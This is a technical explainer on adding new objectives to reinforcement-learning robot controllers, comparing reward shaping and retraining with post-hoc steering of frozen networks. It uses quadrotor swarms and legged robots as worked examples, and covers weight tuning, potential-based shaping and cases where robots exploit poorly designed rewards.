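# Adding new objectives to a trained robot controller: reward shaping and post-hoc steering compared

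## A trained robot controller and a new objective

A trained robot controller is a neural network that turns a robot's measurements into its next movement. Engineers often train one by reinforcement learning. The network steers a simulated robot through a great many trials, a formula called the reward scores every moment, and an algorithm adjusts the network until the scores improve. The reward encodes one objective or a fixed mixture of objectives. Once the robot is in use, its operator may want something the reward left out, such as using less energy, holding a formation, or keeping farther from people.

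There are two broad ways to add a new objective to a trained controller. One is to add a term to the reward and train the network again. The other, post-hoc steering, is to leave the network unchanged, or *frozen*, and attach a steering module that changes the controller's behaviour while it runs. Many steering modules also learn from a reward, so the two approaches differ in whether the optimisation changes the controller itself or the module attached to it.

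### Eight quadrotors

A quadrotor is a small helicopter with four rotors. *Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller trained for teams of eight quadrotors in a simulated room, 10 metres each way, with columns as obstacles. Each quadrotor must reach its own goal position without hitting a column or another quadrotor. About 95 per cent did so in simulation.

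In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) later gave this controller an additional objective. The eight robots now form two groups of four, and each group should hold a square with half-metre sides while it flies to its goals. The base controller, meaning the network before the new objective, does not do this. In one example flight, the start and goal positions both form squares, but the groups still drift apart near an obstacle.

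In reinforcement learning, an *observation* is the list of numbers that the controller receives at one moment. For each quadrotor in this team, it contains forty numbers: the robot's position relative to its goal, its velocity, orientation, rate of rotation and altitude; the relative positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours; and nine distances to nearby obstacles, measured on a small grid around the robot. An *action* is the controller's output, here four numbers between 0 and 1 that set the thrust level of each rotor. The controller, called a *policy* in the research literature, maps each observation to an action. All eight quadrotors use the same network, each on its own observations, and no central computer coordinates them.

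*QuadSwarm* (2023) describes the simulator that Das and colleagues used. Huang, Batra and colleagues tested its speed in 15-second trials, called *episodes*, in which each robot took 100 actions per second, or 1,500 per episode.

The *reward* is a single number that the simulator computes at each step. For the quadrotors, it is the sum of three parts: a penalty that grows with distance from the goal, penalties for collisions and for coming too close to a neighbour, and a group of terms against crashing into the floor, spinning, tilting and using a lot of thrust. Each component is a reward term, and the number that multiplies it is its weight. These weights are unrelated to the weights of a neural network, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

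Adding up the rewards of an episode gives the *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At 100 steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one second away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and one three seconds away for about 5 per cent. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward one second away counts for about 90 per cent. A low discount factor therefore gives a team little credit for a manoeuvre that puts it in formation three seconds later.

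Reinforcement learning searches for the network weights that give the highest average return over many random starting positions and obstacle layouts. Huang, Yang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that improves the network in small steps, and their training curves run to about a billion simulated steps. The reward is used only during training. The finished controller computes thrusts from observations, so changing the reward formula has no effect until someone retrains the network.

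### Two senses of "reward shaping"

Adding terms to a reward goes by the name of *reward shaping*, and the name has a strict and a loose meaning. In the strict one there is a true reward, which defines the task, and the engineer adds a second reward only to make learning faster. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives it as a sum: the learner receives the true reward plus the shaping reward. Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, likewise treat the added rewards as hints about how to complete a task, and their aim is quicker learning with the same final performance. (In this literature "safe" shaping means shaping with some guarantee that it will not harm learning. It has no bearing on harm to people.)

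In the loose sense, reward shaping covers almost any manual work on the reward. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, use "manual reward shaping" to mean defining each term and tuning each weight. Their list of common terms for four-legged robots includes both the robot's task (velocity error) and how it should move (joint torque, mechanical power and the change in action between steps). *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) uses both meanings in one sentence, defining shaping as supplemental rewards that make a problem easier to learn and also calling it the most common name for reward engineering and design methods generally.

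A term's formula does not determine which meaning of shaping applies. In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a predecessor of the quadrotor controller with what they called an auxiliary reward, which penalized spin, thrust and tilt to help the network learn stable flight early in training. An operator who cares about battery life could use the same thrust penalty with a larger weight, but would want low thrust for its own sake. A term for energy or formation is shaping only in the loose sense, because its purpose is to change what the best controller does.

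### Three kinds of new objective

Some objectives express a preference among behaviours that the robot already has. For example, a robot arm that picks up a mug sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim can satisfy a preference for the handle without learning a new movement. The steering method in *Beyond Action Residuals* (Yu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) rests on a similar assumption, that earlier training has supplied the necessary motions and the remaining failures come mostly from choosing, timing or combining them badly. The method raised the average success rate on four real manipulation tasks by 33.7 percentage points, so a controller with a mediocre record may already have most of what it needs. However, *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that existing methods of adapting a controller without retraining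 stay within its action distribution, the range of actions it would produce anyway. On that view, they can handle only preferences that a gradient or a score on sampled actions can express.

Other objectives are limits that must hold at all times, so keeping a metre away from people on average does not satisfy a one-metre limit. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so training can favour a controller that occasionally breaks the limit if doing so shortens its flights enough. The quadrotor controller had collision penalties in its reward from the start, yet in Huang, Yang and colleagues' simulations about one robot in twenty still hit something during an episode. In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) collected 2,600 simulated set-ups in which this controller collided at least once. Adding a steering module cut the total number of collisions by nearly 90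 per cent but did not eliminate them. Enforcing a limit requires checking each command before it reaches the motors. Even that check relies on accurate knowledge of where the robots and obstacles are, as Das, Chiu and colleagues point out.

A new objective may also require behaviour that the robot has never shown, such as a team of quadrotors holding a square formation as it flies. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained with either one goal point shared by the whole team or an unrelated random point for each quadrotor, and neither setup rewards holding a shape in flight. Batra and colleagues did train on goals arranged as grids, circles and cubes, but they rewarded each quadrotor for getting close to its own goal and avoiding collisions, whatever shape the team had on the way. Picking among the base controller's usual actions is therefore unlikely to produce a square that holds its shape in flight.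 Some part of the system has to learn what a square requires, from a reward or from demonstrations.

The line between a preference and a new behaviour is unclear. Das and colleagues (2026) obtained square formations from the frozen quadrotor controller by altering its activations, the numbers that an inner layer of the network produces for a given observation. The later layers could evidently already generate all the thrusts that formation flight needs, and only the coordination among the four robots was missing. A sensible first step is to run the base controller many times and watch for the desired behaviour. If it sometimes appears, it is probably a matter of preference. If it never does, the engineer will need to do some training whichever method they choose.

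### Information that the controller does not receive

An objective can also depend on facts that are missing from the observation. Besides formation flight, Das and colleagues (2026) gave the quadrotors a task in which the team should reach its goals while staying out of view of three surveillance cameras as much as possible. Each camera covers a radius of 2.5 metres. None of the forty numbers the base controller observes describes a camera. If two rooms differ only in whether one camera is on the left or the right, the controller receives the same observation and responds the same way in both, and that response is likely to be wrong in at least one of them.

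Adding a reward term does not fix this. A controller retrained with a penalty for being in view, but with the same forty numbers as input, could at best learn general habits, such as flying fast, that shorten exposure wherever the cameras are. Batra and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained "blind" quadrotors, which lacked the part of the network that processes information about neighbours. These quadrotors got close to their targets but could not avoid each other, although the reward penalised collisions.

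The square formation has a milder version of the problem. Each robot has three teammates but observes only its two nearest neighbours, and the observation doesn't identify which group they belong to. A quadrotor from the other group that passes close by can therefore replace a teammate in the observation. Das and colleagues (2026) gave their steering module inputs that the base controller lacks: the distance, relative position and relative velocity of all three teammates for the formation task, and nine distances to the edge of the nearest surveillance zone for the camera task. Retraining the controller instead would require similar additional inputs. Either way, the robot needs a way to get this information in flight, whether from a sensor, a radio link or a map.

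### Where to intervene

Training turns the reward into network weights. On the robot, the weights turn an observation into activations and the activations into a probability distribution over actions, and one action from that distribution goes to the motors as a command. There are four places along this path to step in:

- At the reward and the weights, an engineer changes the reward and trains again, either continuing from the existing weights (fine-tuning) or starting from random ones (training from scratch).
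- At the inner activations, a steering module changes some of the numbers that pass between the layers of the frozen network, as in the quadrotor formation study.
- At the sampling of actions, a module shifts the distribution from which the controller draws, or picks among several candidate actions; Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Policy Steering*, for example, shift the draw with the difference between two small added networks.
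- At the final command, a module adds a correction to the finished action, or a safety filter replaces the action with the nearest one judged safe.

Every item after the first leaves the base controller frozen, but the modules get their guidance from different sources. Das and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on a reward with terms for the square, the goal and crashes, and maximised a discounted return of the kind given above. Yu and colleagues also used a reward, which was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The collision study of 2025 used no reward, and its module learned to predict the activations that come before a crash. Ning and colleagues worked from demonstrations. A safety filter may involve no learning and instead solve a small optimisation problem at every step. Retraining doesn't require a reward either, since engineers can also fine-tune a controller to imitate demonstrations.

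An operator who wants the old behaviour back can switch off a steering module, which restores the base controller as it was. Fine-tuning changes the controller's own weights, so undoing it requires a saved copy of the old ones.

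## Adding a reward term and training again

To build a new objective into the controller itself, an engineer writes a reward term, scales it and chooses its weight. The engineer then decides whether to fine-tune the existing controller or train from scratch, runs the training, inspects the behaviour and adjusts. Choosing the weight is the hardest of these steps because it determines how much performance on the old task the robot gives up for the new objective.

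### The reward as a weighted sum

Most rewards for walking robots are weighted sums. If $r_i$ is the value of one term at a given step and $w_i$ is its weight, the reward at that step is

$$r = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

and a new objective adds one more product, $w_{\text{new}}\, r_{\text{new}}$, to the sum. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, give the full list of terms and weights for seven walking robots that learn to follow speed commands over rough ground. The table shows some of them for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, three smaller four-legged robots from the company Unitree, and Unitree's humanoid H1. Positive weights reward and negative weights penalise.

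| Term | How the term measures it | ANYmal B, D | Unitree A1, Go1, Go2 | Unitree H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal speed matches the command | $\exp(-\text{error}^2/0.25)$ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Turning speed matches the command | $\exp(-\text{error}^2/0.25)$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Vertical speed of the body | square | −2.0 | −2.0 | not used |
| Joint torque | sum of squares | −0.00001 | −0.0002 | not used |
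| Joint acceleration | sum of squares | −0.00000025 | −0.00000025 | −0.000000125 |
| Change in action since the last step | sum of squares | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Failure, such as a fall | 1 when it happens | not used | not used | −200 |

A term with a tiny weight can still matter, because the raw quantities differ so much in size. Suppose each of the A1's twelve joints exerts 10 newton-metres. The squared torques add up to 1,200, so a weight of −0.0002 gives a penalty of 0.24 per step, compared with a reward of at most 1.5 for speed tracking. With ANYmal's weight, the same torques would give a penalty of only 0.012. ANYmal is much heavier and needs larger torques, which probably explains most of the twentyfold difference between the weights. Copying a weight from one robot to another is therefore risky even when the formula is the same.

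### Writing and scaling the term

"Use less energy" has to become a quantity that the simulator can compute at every step, and the choice of quantity affects which behaviors are penalized. A robot that stands still on bent legs exerts torque without moving its joints. A penalty on squared torque discourages this posture, but a penalty on mechanical power, which is torque times joint speed, is zero. *Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) includes both penalties in its 23-term reward.

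A term's effect also depends on its formula. The speed terms in the table are exponentials, so their value can never exceed their weight. An error of 0.5 metres per second gives 37 per cent of the maximum reward, and an error of 1 metre per second gives about 2 per cent. Squared penalties have no such limit, so the penalty for a single violent movement can outweigh the reward for many steps of good walking.

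A simple way to scale a new term is to run the base controller, record the term's typical value, and divide by it. The term is then around 1 per step before weighting, so its weight can be compared with the others. Bohlinger and Peters also average joint terms over the number of joints, so that a humanoid is not penalized more than a four-legged robot just because it has more motors. They multiply every weight by the length of a control step, a fiftieth of a second.

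Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) explain in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* that an added reward may make no difference if its scaling factor is too small, and that it dominates the base reward and distracts the learner if the factor is too large. Finding a good factor takes extra trials. Their added rewards were hints to speed up learning, where a bad factor wastes time. When the added reward represents an objective, the factor also determines which behaviour the robot ends up with.

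### Choosing the weight

An invented example shows how. A robot can walk fast, walk slowly or stand still. Over one episode, fast walking scores 10 on the task and costs 6 units of energy, slow walking scores 8 and costs 3, and standing still scores 2 (for staying upright) and costs nothing. With an energy weight of $w$, the totals are

$$\text{fast: } 10 - 6w \qquad \text{slow: } 8 - 3w \qquad \text{still: } 2$$

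Fast walking has the highest total reward when $w$ is below 2/3, and slow walking has the highest when $w$ is between 2/3 and 2. Above 2, standing still is best because the energy penalty for walking exceeds the task reward.

The best gait changes abruptly at certain weights. Raising the weight from 0.7 to 1.9 nearly triples the penalty but leaves the best gait unchanged, while raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 stops the robot. The engineer cannot calculate these thresholds beforehand because they depend on the scores of gaits the robot has not yet learned, so in practice the engineer trains with several weights and compares the results.

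### A gait that no weight selects

Now give the robot a medium gait that scores 8.5 on the task and costs 4.8 units of energy.

| Gait | Task score | Energy | Total at $w=0.5$ | Total at $w=1$ | Total at $w=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | **7** | 4 | −5 |
| Medium | 8.5 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 3.7 | −3.5 |
| Slow | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | **5** | 0.5 |
| Still | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The medium gait doesn't rank first at any weight $w$, because it beats fast walking only if $w$ is above 1.25 and slow walking only if $w$ is below about 0.28. But if the robot's battery holds 5 units per trip, the medium gait is the best choice. Fast walking would drain the battery before the end of the trip, and slow walking scores half a point less.

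Plotting each gait as a point, with energy on the horizontal axis and task score on the vertical axis, shows why. For a given $w$, all points with the same total lie on a straight line with slope $w$, and maximising the total means sliding this line upwards until it touches the last gait. The medium gait uses 4.8 units of energy and scores 8.5, which is below the straight line joining the slow and fast gaits, since that line is at 9.2 there. Whatever its slope, the sliding line therefore passes the medium gait before it reaches at least one of the other two, so no value of $w$ selects the medium gait. An energy limit of 5 instead removes every point to the right of 5 and selects the highest of the rest, whether it lies above or below a line between two others.

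The medium gait is the best single gait, but a mixture of gaits can score higher. A robot that walks fast on 60 per cent of its trips and slowly on the other 40 per cent also uses 4.8 units on average, and it scores 9.2. This mixture is better than the medium gait if the limit applies to the monthly electricity bill, but if the limit applies to each trip, the fast trips break it.

The training algorithm can bring the problem back even if the engineer writes the objective as a limit. A common method raises $w$ while the robot exceeds the limit and lowers $w$ while the robot stays below it. In this example, $w$ would hover around 2/3, where fast and slow walking score equally, and the robot would alternate between them without settling on the medium gait.

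### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

It would be convenient to have a kind of reward term that is guaranteed not to damage the original task. One exists. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an engineer can add a reward of a particular form without changing which policies are best. The form starts from a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every state, where the state is the complete situation of the robot and its surroundings. For a robot on its way to a goal, the potential might be minus the remaining distance. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

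$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the return. This is potential-based shaping.

The proof rests on a cancellation. Over three steps, from state $s_0$ to state $s_3$, the discounted extra rewards are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

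Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The same happens on a path of any length, so after $n$ steps the extra rewards add up to $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$.

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on what the robot does, but the final potential can, and that could change how policies rank. The standard fix, described in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. The extra rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy, so all returns from a given start shift by the same amount and their order stays the same.

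The cancellation holds along every path, however the robot chose its actions. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this to extend the guarantee to controllers that observe only part of their surroundings, as most robots do. The paper also calculates the error that remains if a time limit ends an episode early and the potential is not reset. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 324 steps, the error is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential.

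This guarantee makes potential-based shaping useless for adding an objective. Suppose the engineer of the walking robot uses the charge left in the battery as the potential, and the robot starts with 10 units. Ignoring discounting, fast walking loses 6 points during the episode, slow walking loses 3 and standing still loses none, which looks like an energy penalty. But at the end of the episode the potential drops to zero, so each gait also loses points for its remaining charge: 4 for fast walking, 7 for slow walking and 10 for standing still. Every gait loses 10 points in total, so saving energy earns nothing. If the engineer leaves out the final reset, the term does reward saving energy, but the guarantee no longer holds.

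Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the engineer knows more about the task, adding a reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy score highest. This does not always happen. The energy penalty with a weight of 0.5 is not potential-based, and fast walking still scores highest. But the theorem does not guarantee this in advance, and a penalty that never changes which policy scores highest has not added an objective either.

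Some designs use both kinds of term as separate parts of the reward. In *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one part of the added reward is built from a potential that includes the robot's mechanical energy, and the other subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the effort in each action. The potential is meant to speed up learning. The effort penalty deliberately changes the best policy, and Liao and colleagues say this gives up some task performance for energy efficiency. In theory, an engineer can replace the potential without changing the best policy's trade-off between the two, which depends only on $\lambda$.

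Training does not always find the best policy, so even potential-based shaping can affect the resulting controller. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* reports that, for several algorithms, this shaping has the same effect as giving the learner different initial estimates of how much each action will earn. The choice of potential can therefore help or hinder learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with a simulated agent that had to cross a line of lava through a single gap. A potential based on the shortest walkable path made learning faster. One based on straight-line distance brought no clear benefit and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training.

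The potential resets to zero at the end of the episode, which helps to explain the deaths. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava raised the straight-line potential from about −0.5 to zero, earning about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Stepping into the lava is never worthwhile over a whole episode, but early in training the agent responds to the rewards for single steps. When the researchers replaced the shaping with a bonus that rewarded progress and did not penalize retreat, none of 20 runs learned the task.

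### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

Fine-tuning and training from scratch both need the simulator and its settings for random variation. Ha and colleagues describe how engineers add noise to the robot's parameters and surroundings during training so that the controller can work on a real robot. A controller retrained without this noise could save energy in simulation but make a real robot fall over.

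Both options also need the original reward and its weights. If the engineer trained the walking robot on the energy term alone, the best behavior would be to stand still, however the term was weighted. The team that built the controller can easily meet this requirement, but a customer who received only the finished network may be unable to.

Fine-tuning also needs the saved base controller. Having the saved *critic* helps too. This is a second network that many algorithms train alongside the controller to predict future reward. The critic learned its predictions under the old reward, so they are wrong at first and can push the early updates in a bad direction. If the new objective requires new inputs, such as distances to teammates, the engineer has to enlarge the trained network without changing its initial behavior, for instance by setting the new connections' weights to zero at the start.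 Training from scratch avoids these problems because the engineer can build a new network with whatever inputs the objective requires.

Training from scratch, however, requires the computation of a full training run. Sabatini and colleagues use one ordinary graphics card to train with 8,192 simulated robots in parallel, for up to 800 rounds of 24 steps each. Each step lasts a fiftieth of a second, so the maximum of 157 million steps equals about 36 days of continuous walking for a single robot. The quadrotor controller took roughly a billion steps. Bohlinger and Peters report about 7 to 9 hours for an initial training run in which the controller learns to handle many variations of a single robot's body.

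Fine-tuning can be much shorter than training from scratch when the new behaviour is close to the old one, since the robot can already walk. But a controller that has settled into one gait may not try a very different one often enough to learn that it gets a higher reward. Further training can also make the controller lose skills it had.

The number of runs often matters more than the length of each. Testing five reward weights with three random starting points each takes 15 runs, or five days if each run takes eight hours and they run one after another. Fine-tuning shortens each run but does not remove the need to search for a weight.

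A short fine-tuning run could in principle take place on the real robot, without a simulator. Proximal policy optimisation suits this poorly because it discards its data after every update. Sabatini and colleagues therefore adapted soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past experience and reuses it, until it matched proximal policy optimisation in simulation, though it needed more computing time. They leave fine-tuning on hardware to future work. When the reward changes, the engineer also has to recalculate the stored rewards, which were calculated with the old formula. This is possible only if the stored data include what the new term measures.

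### Training, inspecting and adjusting

Training from scratch with all penalties at full strength can fail before the robot has learned to walk, because its first attempts bring more penalty than reward. Bohlinger and Peters multiply their penalties by a number that rises from 0 to 1 as the robot improves. They also replace a negative total with zero, then add one small reward for staying upright. Without this floor, a robot that loses points at every step could score better by falling early and ending the episode. However, when other penalties have already pushed the total below zero, a new penalty on energy use has no effect.

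The total reward at the end of training is a poor guide to the result. In the gait example, slow walking scores 6.5 with an energy weight of 0.5 and 5 with a weight of 1, so the second controller looks worse even though the robot moves in exactly the same way. The engineer should instead measure the original task score and the energy use separately, in the same units for every run, and test the base controller in the same trials. Someone should also watch the robot. Sabatini and colleagues found that high final rewards did not always mean natural movement, notably on the humanoid G1, and they suggest that its reward may need re-examining.

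The engineer can use these measurements to decide what to change. If energy use has hardly moved, the engineer can raise the weight, after checking that a floor on the reward is not cancelling the term. If the robot barely walks, the weight is too high or the penalty was introduced too early. If a small change in weight makes the robot switch gaits and skip the desired compromise between them, the engineer should stop adjusting the weight and specify the energy limit directly.

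## What goes wrong when reward terms are added

An added reward term can spoil a controller. It may outweigh the original task, or the robot may score well on it through unwanted behaviour. A term may also work on one robot or kind of ground and fail on another. More computing power helps an engineer find a better weight for a term, but it does not correct a term that measures the wrong thing.

### The new term crowds out the task

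If an energy penalty has too large a weight, the robot earns the most reward by standing still, and terms that look harmless can do similar damage. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested three such terms on a simulated two-legged robot, the MIT Humanoid, which had to run and turn at commanded speeds. They first tuned a baseline reward for speed, turning, low effort and not falling. They then kept its weights fixed and added a reward for keeping the torso upright, holding the body near a height of 0.6 metres, or keeping the legs symmetrical and pointing forwards. They found a weight that worked for each term, then trained controllers with weights from one tenth to ten times that value.

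As the weight on an added term rose, the robot followed that term more closely and lost baseline reward, because the term made up more of the total reward. At the tuned weight, a perfectly upright torso earns 5 points per step, while perfect speed and turning together earn 15. At ten times that weight, the torso alone earns 50. Of the three added terms, the upright term reduced baseline reward the most, because a running body leans into turns and rocks with every stride. An operator who wants a level torso, perhaps to steady a camera, will have to accept somewhat worse running.

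The loss was visible because Jeon and colleagues compared their controllers on the baseline reward alone. Another warning sign was that, by the middle of training, nearly all the simulated robots were earning close to the maximum for the added terms. Staying upright is easier to learn than running. If a new term reaches its maximum early while the old task score stalls, the new term's weight is probably too high.

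The weight at which crowding out begins also depends on the robot. Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a single controller on walking and energy together and ran it on a real AlienGo, a four-legged robot from Unitree. With an energy weight of 0.5, the robot sank into a crouch, and its motors produced too little torque to hold it up. The same kind of controller was stable on the smaller Go1 with weights up to 1.0. A larger robot needs more effort just to stand, which may be why 0.5 was too high for the AlienGo. This was a single qualitative comparison without measured heights or torques, so it does not show where the threshold lies. Logging body height would have made the problem visible during training.

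Crowding out can also start when the robot gets worse at its task while the penalties stay the same. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) adapted a four-legged Unitree Go2 to walking in shoes by training a small module around its frozen controller. The controller's original reward had two terms for following speed commands and thirteen for other things, such as posture, smoothness and foot movement. When the thirteen kept non-zero weights during the adaptation, the robot stood still or walked too cautiously. *SHOES* reports this in one sentence, without numbers. The thirteen terms came from the original reward, but a newly added penalty could have the same effect.

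The formula for the speed term probably contributed. In the original reward it was $\exp(-\text{error}^2/0.25)$. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 0.3 metres per second has an error of 0.3, so it gets 70 per cent of the speed reward and avoids most penalties for moving. For the adaptation, Tsuruhara and colleagues removed all thirteen other terms and, except at very low speeds, made the tolerance for speed errors proportional to the commanded speed, so standing still earned almost no reward.

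In simulation, 30,000 steps of adaptation raised the robot's speed in the commanded directions in flat shoes from 67 to 93.5 per cent of its barefoot speed. On four other kinds of footwear, the average measure of abrupt changes in action rose from 0.725 to 0.790, so the robot moved somewhat less smoothly without the penalties.

To check whether a new reward might teach the robot to stand still, an engineer can calculate before training what a motionless robot would score under it. If that score is close to the base controller's, the reward provides little incentive to keep walking.

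### The robot meets the term in an unintended way

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known early case. The learner controlled a simulated bicycle and received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, because each lap earned reward while the bicycle approached the goal and lost none while it moved away.

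If a bicycle controller earns one point for every metre it rides towards the goal and loses none for riding away, it can collect points by circling. With ten metres of approach in each lap, a hundred laps earn a thousand points without bringing the bicycle any closer. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a theorem on potential-based shaping. Under a potential based on distance to the goal, riding ten metres away loses as many points as riding ten metres closer earns, apart from discounting, so circling earns no net reward.

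The fix does not cover rewards that accumulate while the robot does nothing useful. Rewards for walking robots, for example, often include a bonus for every time step on which the robot stays upright. *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from a test of Eureka, a method in which a language model writes the reward code. The simulated humanoid was supposed to walk, but in 150 test episodes across three training runs, it stood at normal height, wiggled its legs, and ended each episode within 3 millimetres of where it began.

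Earlier in training, this controller earned 4.73 points per step, close to the bonus of 5 for staying up. A controller that walked earned 4.37, because walking used more effort. The wiggling was also jerkier than walking, with joint accelerations about 46 per cent higher. The failure was visible in the distance travelled, but not in the reward or episode length.

A penalty for violent movement can also produce odd behaviour. Fu and colleagues' PhySA method raises the penalties on fast-moving joints during training, and the robot learned to move a few joints and hold most of the others almost still. The average spread of the commands to each joint fell from 0.353 to 0.144. Joint speeds fell by 35 per cent while torques rose by 6 per cent, and two hip joints accounted for 95 per cent of the net power saving.

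Reducing movement unevenly across the joints saves power, but it is a failure if the operator wanted an evenly relaxed gait. An average over all joints cannot distinguish an even reduction from an uneven one, so the engineer should plot each joint's movement separately.

The evidence for PhySA's benefit is weak. In the main training run, joint acceleration was 59.5 per cent lower than with the baseline method, but when the training was repeated from three random starting points, the reduction was only 7.2 per cent, which could be due to chance. The humanoid in the main run fell after about 1.9 seconds on average, which is only long enough for the first few steps, and its gait might not have stayed smooth for longer. In a separate comparison after 2.6 million steps, PhySA's joint accelerations were 26 to 32 per cent lower than those of three other methods, but the robot also fell sooner, making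 its episodes 37 to 60 per cent shorter, so it did not meet the objective.

Fu and colleagues also used a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to rate how good the gait looked. They gave about 100 clips to each of four such models, and all four gave higher ratings to jerkier clips, with an average correlation of 0.66 between jerkiness and rating. The clips came from two differently trained controllers, so part of the correlation reflects the difference between them. Even so, using such ratings as a reward for smoothness would require the opposite correlation.

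In one trial run with these ratings, the robot learned to sit down. It had been falling often, so its ratings were near zero, which the reward formula converted into a penalty of up to 0.4 per step. The training code applied the same rating to every step for 200,000 steps, until the next rating arrived, so the term could not reward one posture more than another and only made staying up less valuable. In response, Fu and colleagues cut the term's weight to a fifth whenever the average episode was shorter than 100 steps.

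In all these cases the reward looked acceptable. To catch such behaviour, an engineer needs measurements that are not part of the reward, such as distance covered, time before a fall and the range of each joint.

### Terms that suit one situation and fail in another

Sometimes a reward term produces the behaviour the engineer intended, but the robot meets conditions in which that behaviour is wrong. Margolis and Agrawal (2022) demonstrated this in *Walk These Ways* with a Unitree Go1 trained only on flat ground. Their controller had eight extra inputs for style of movement, including stepping frequency, body height, stance width and how high the feet lift, which let them compare several gaits without retraining.

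An ordinary reward fixes gait preferences during training, for instance with a term for foot height, and so decides in advance where the robot will struggle. A high stepping frequency let the robot sprint on slippery ground, where a low frequency failed, but stairs required a low frequency and high steps. A wide stance with low steps kept the robot on its feet when someone shoved its legs, while the gait that had worked for sprinting did not. Margolis and Agrawal point out that rewarding a constant distance between the left and right feet, a plausible term for stance width, penalises fast turns, in which the feet have to move sideways relative to each other.

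These tests on the real robot were demonstrations without success counts. The simulated tests were more precise and showed smaller differences. On ground with platforms up to 16 centimetres high, a comparison controller without the style terms survived for 83 per cent of the maximum episode length, down from 100 per cent on flat ground. The adjustable controller reached 88 per cent when trotting and 82 per cent when pronking, a gait in which all four feet leave the ground together.

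The effect on energy was larger at low speeds. At 1 metre per second, the comparison controller used 35 watts of mechanical power and the trot used 24. At 3 metres per second, they used 102 and 98 watts. The comparison controller's reward penalised torque and joint speed but had no term for power, and training produced a gait that wasted power.

The right weight also changes with the task. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated dog to walk and to run with the same energy penalty term. A weight of 0.1 worked for walking, but the dog crawled when it was supposed to run. With a weight of 0.01, it ran.

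Constants inside a term cause similar problems. In Fu and colleagues' reward, the robot received its bonus for staying up only while its torso was above 1.1 metres. When they moved the reward to the Unitree G1, a humanoid that stands at about 0.8 metres, the bonus never applied and the robot lost 10 points on every step. After they scaled the threshold to the robot's height, the bonus applied on 94 per cent of steps. The simulator also affects a term's strength. A coarser physics time step made the measured joint acceleration nearly five times larger, so a penalty on acceleration would have been much stronger at the same weight.

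A single average score can hide these problems, so the engineer should report results separately for each terrain, speed and robot, and record how often each term is active. A bonus that applies on none of the steps, or on all of them, is probably not having its intended effect.

### Potential-based forms

Jeon and colleagues repeated their weight sweep with the added term in potential-based form, which rewards the robot at each step for becoming more upright than at the previous step, whereas the direct form rewards it for being upright. Across the same hundredfold range of weights, performance on the baseline reward changed much less than with the direct form. At the tuned weights, the variance between ten training runs was about half as large, although training was only marginally faster.

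They departed from the theorem in one respect, setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 in the shaping formula because the value the theorem requires made training unstable. This gave up the exact guarantee. The instability arose because, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that holds a potential of 1 receives $0.99 \times 1 - 1 = -0.01$ at every step, a small penalty for staying in a good posture. With $\gamma = 1$, it receives zero.

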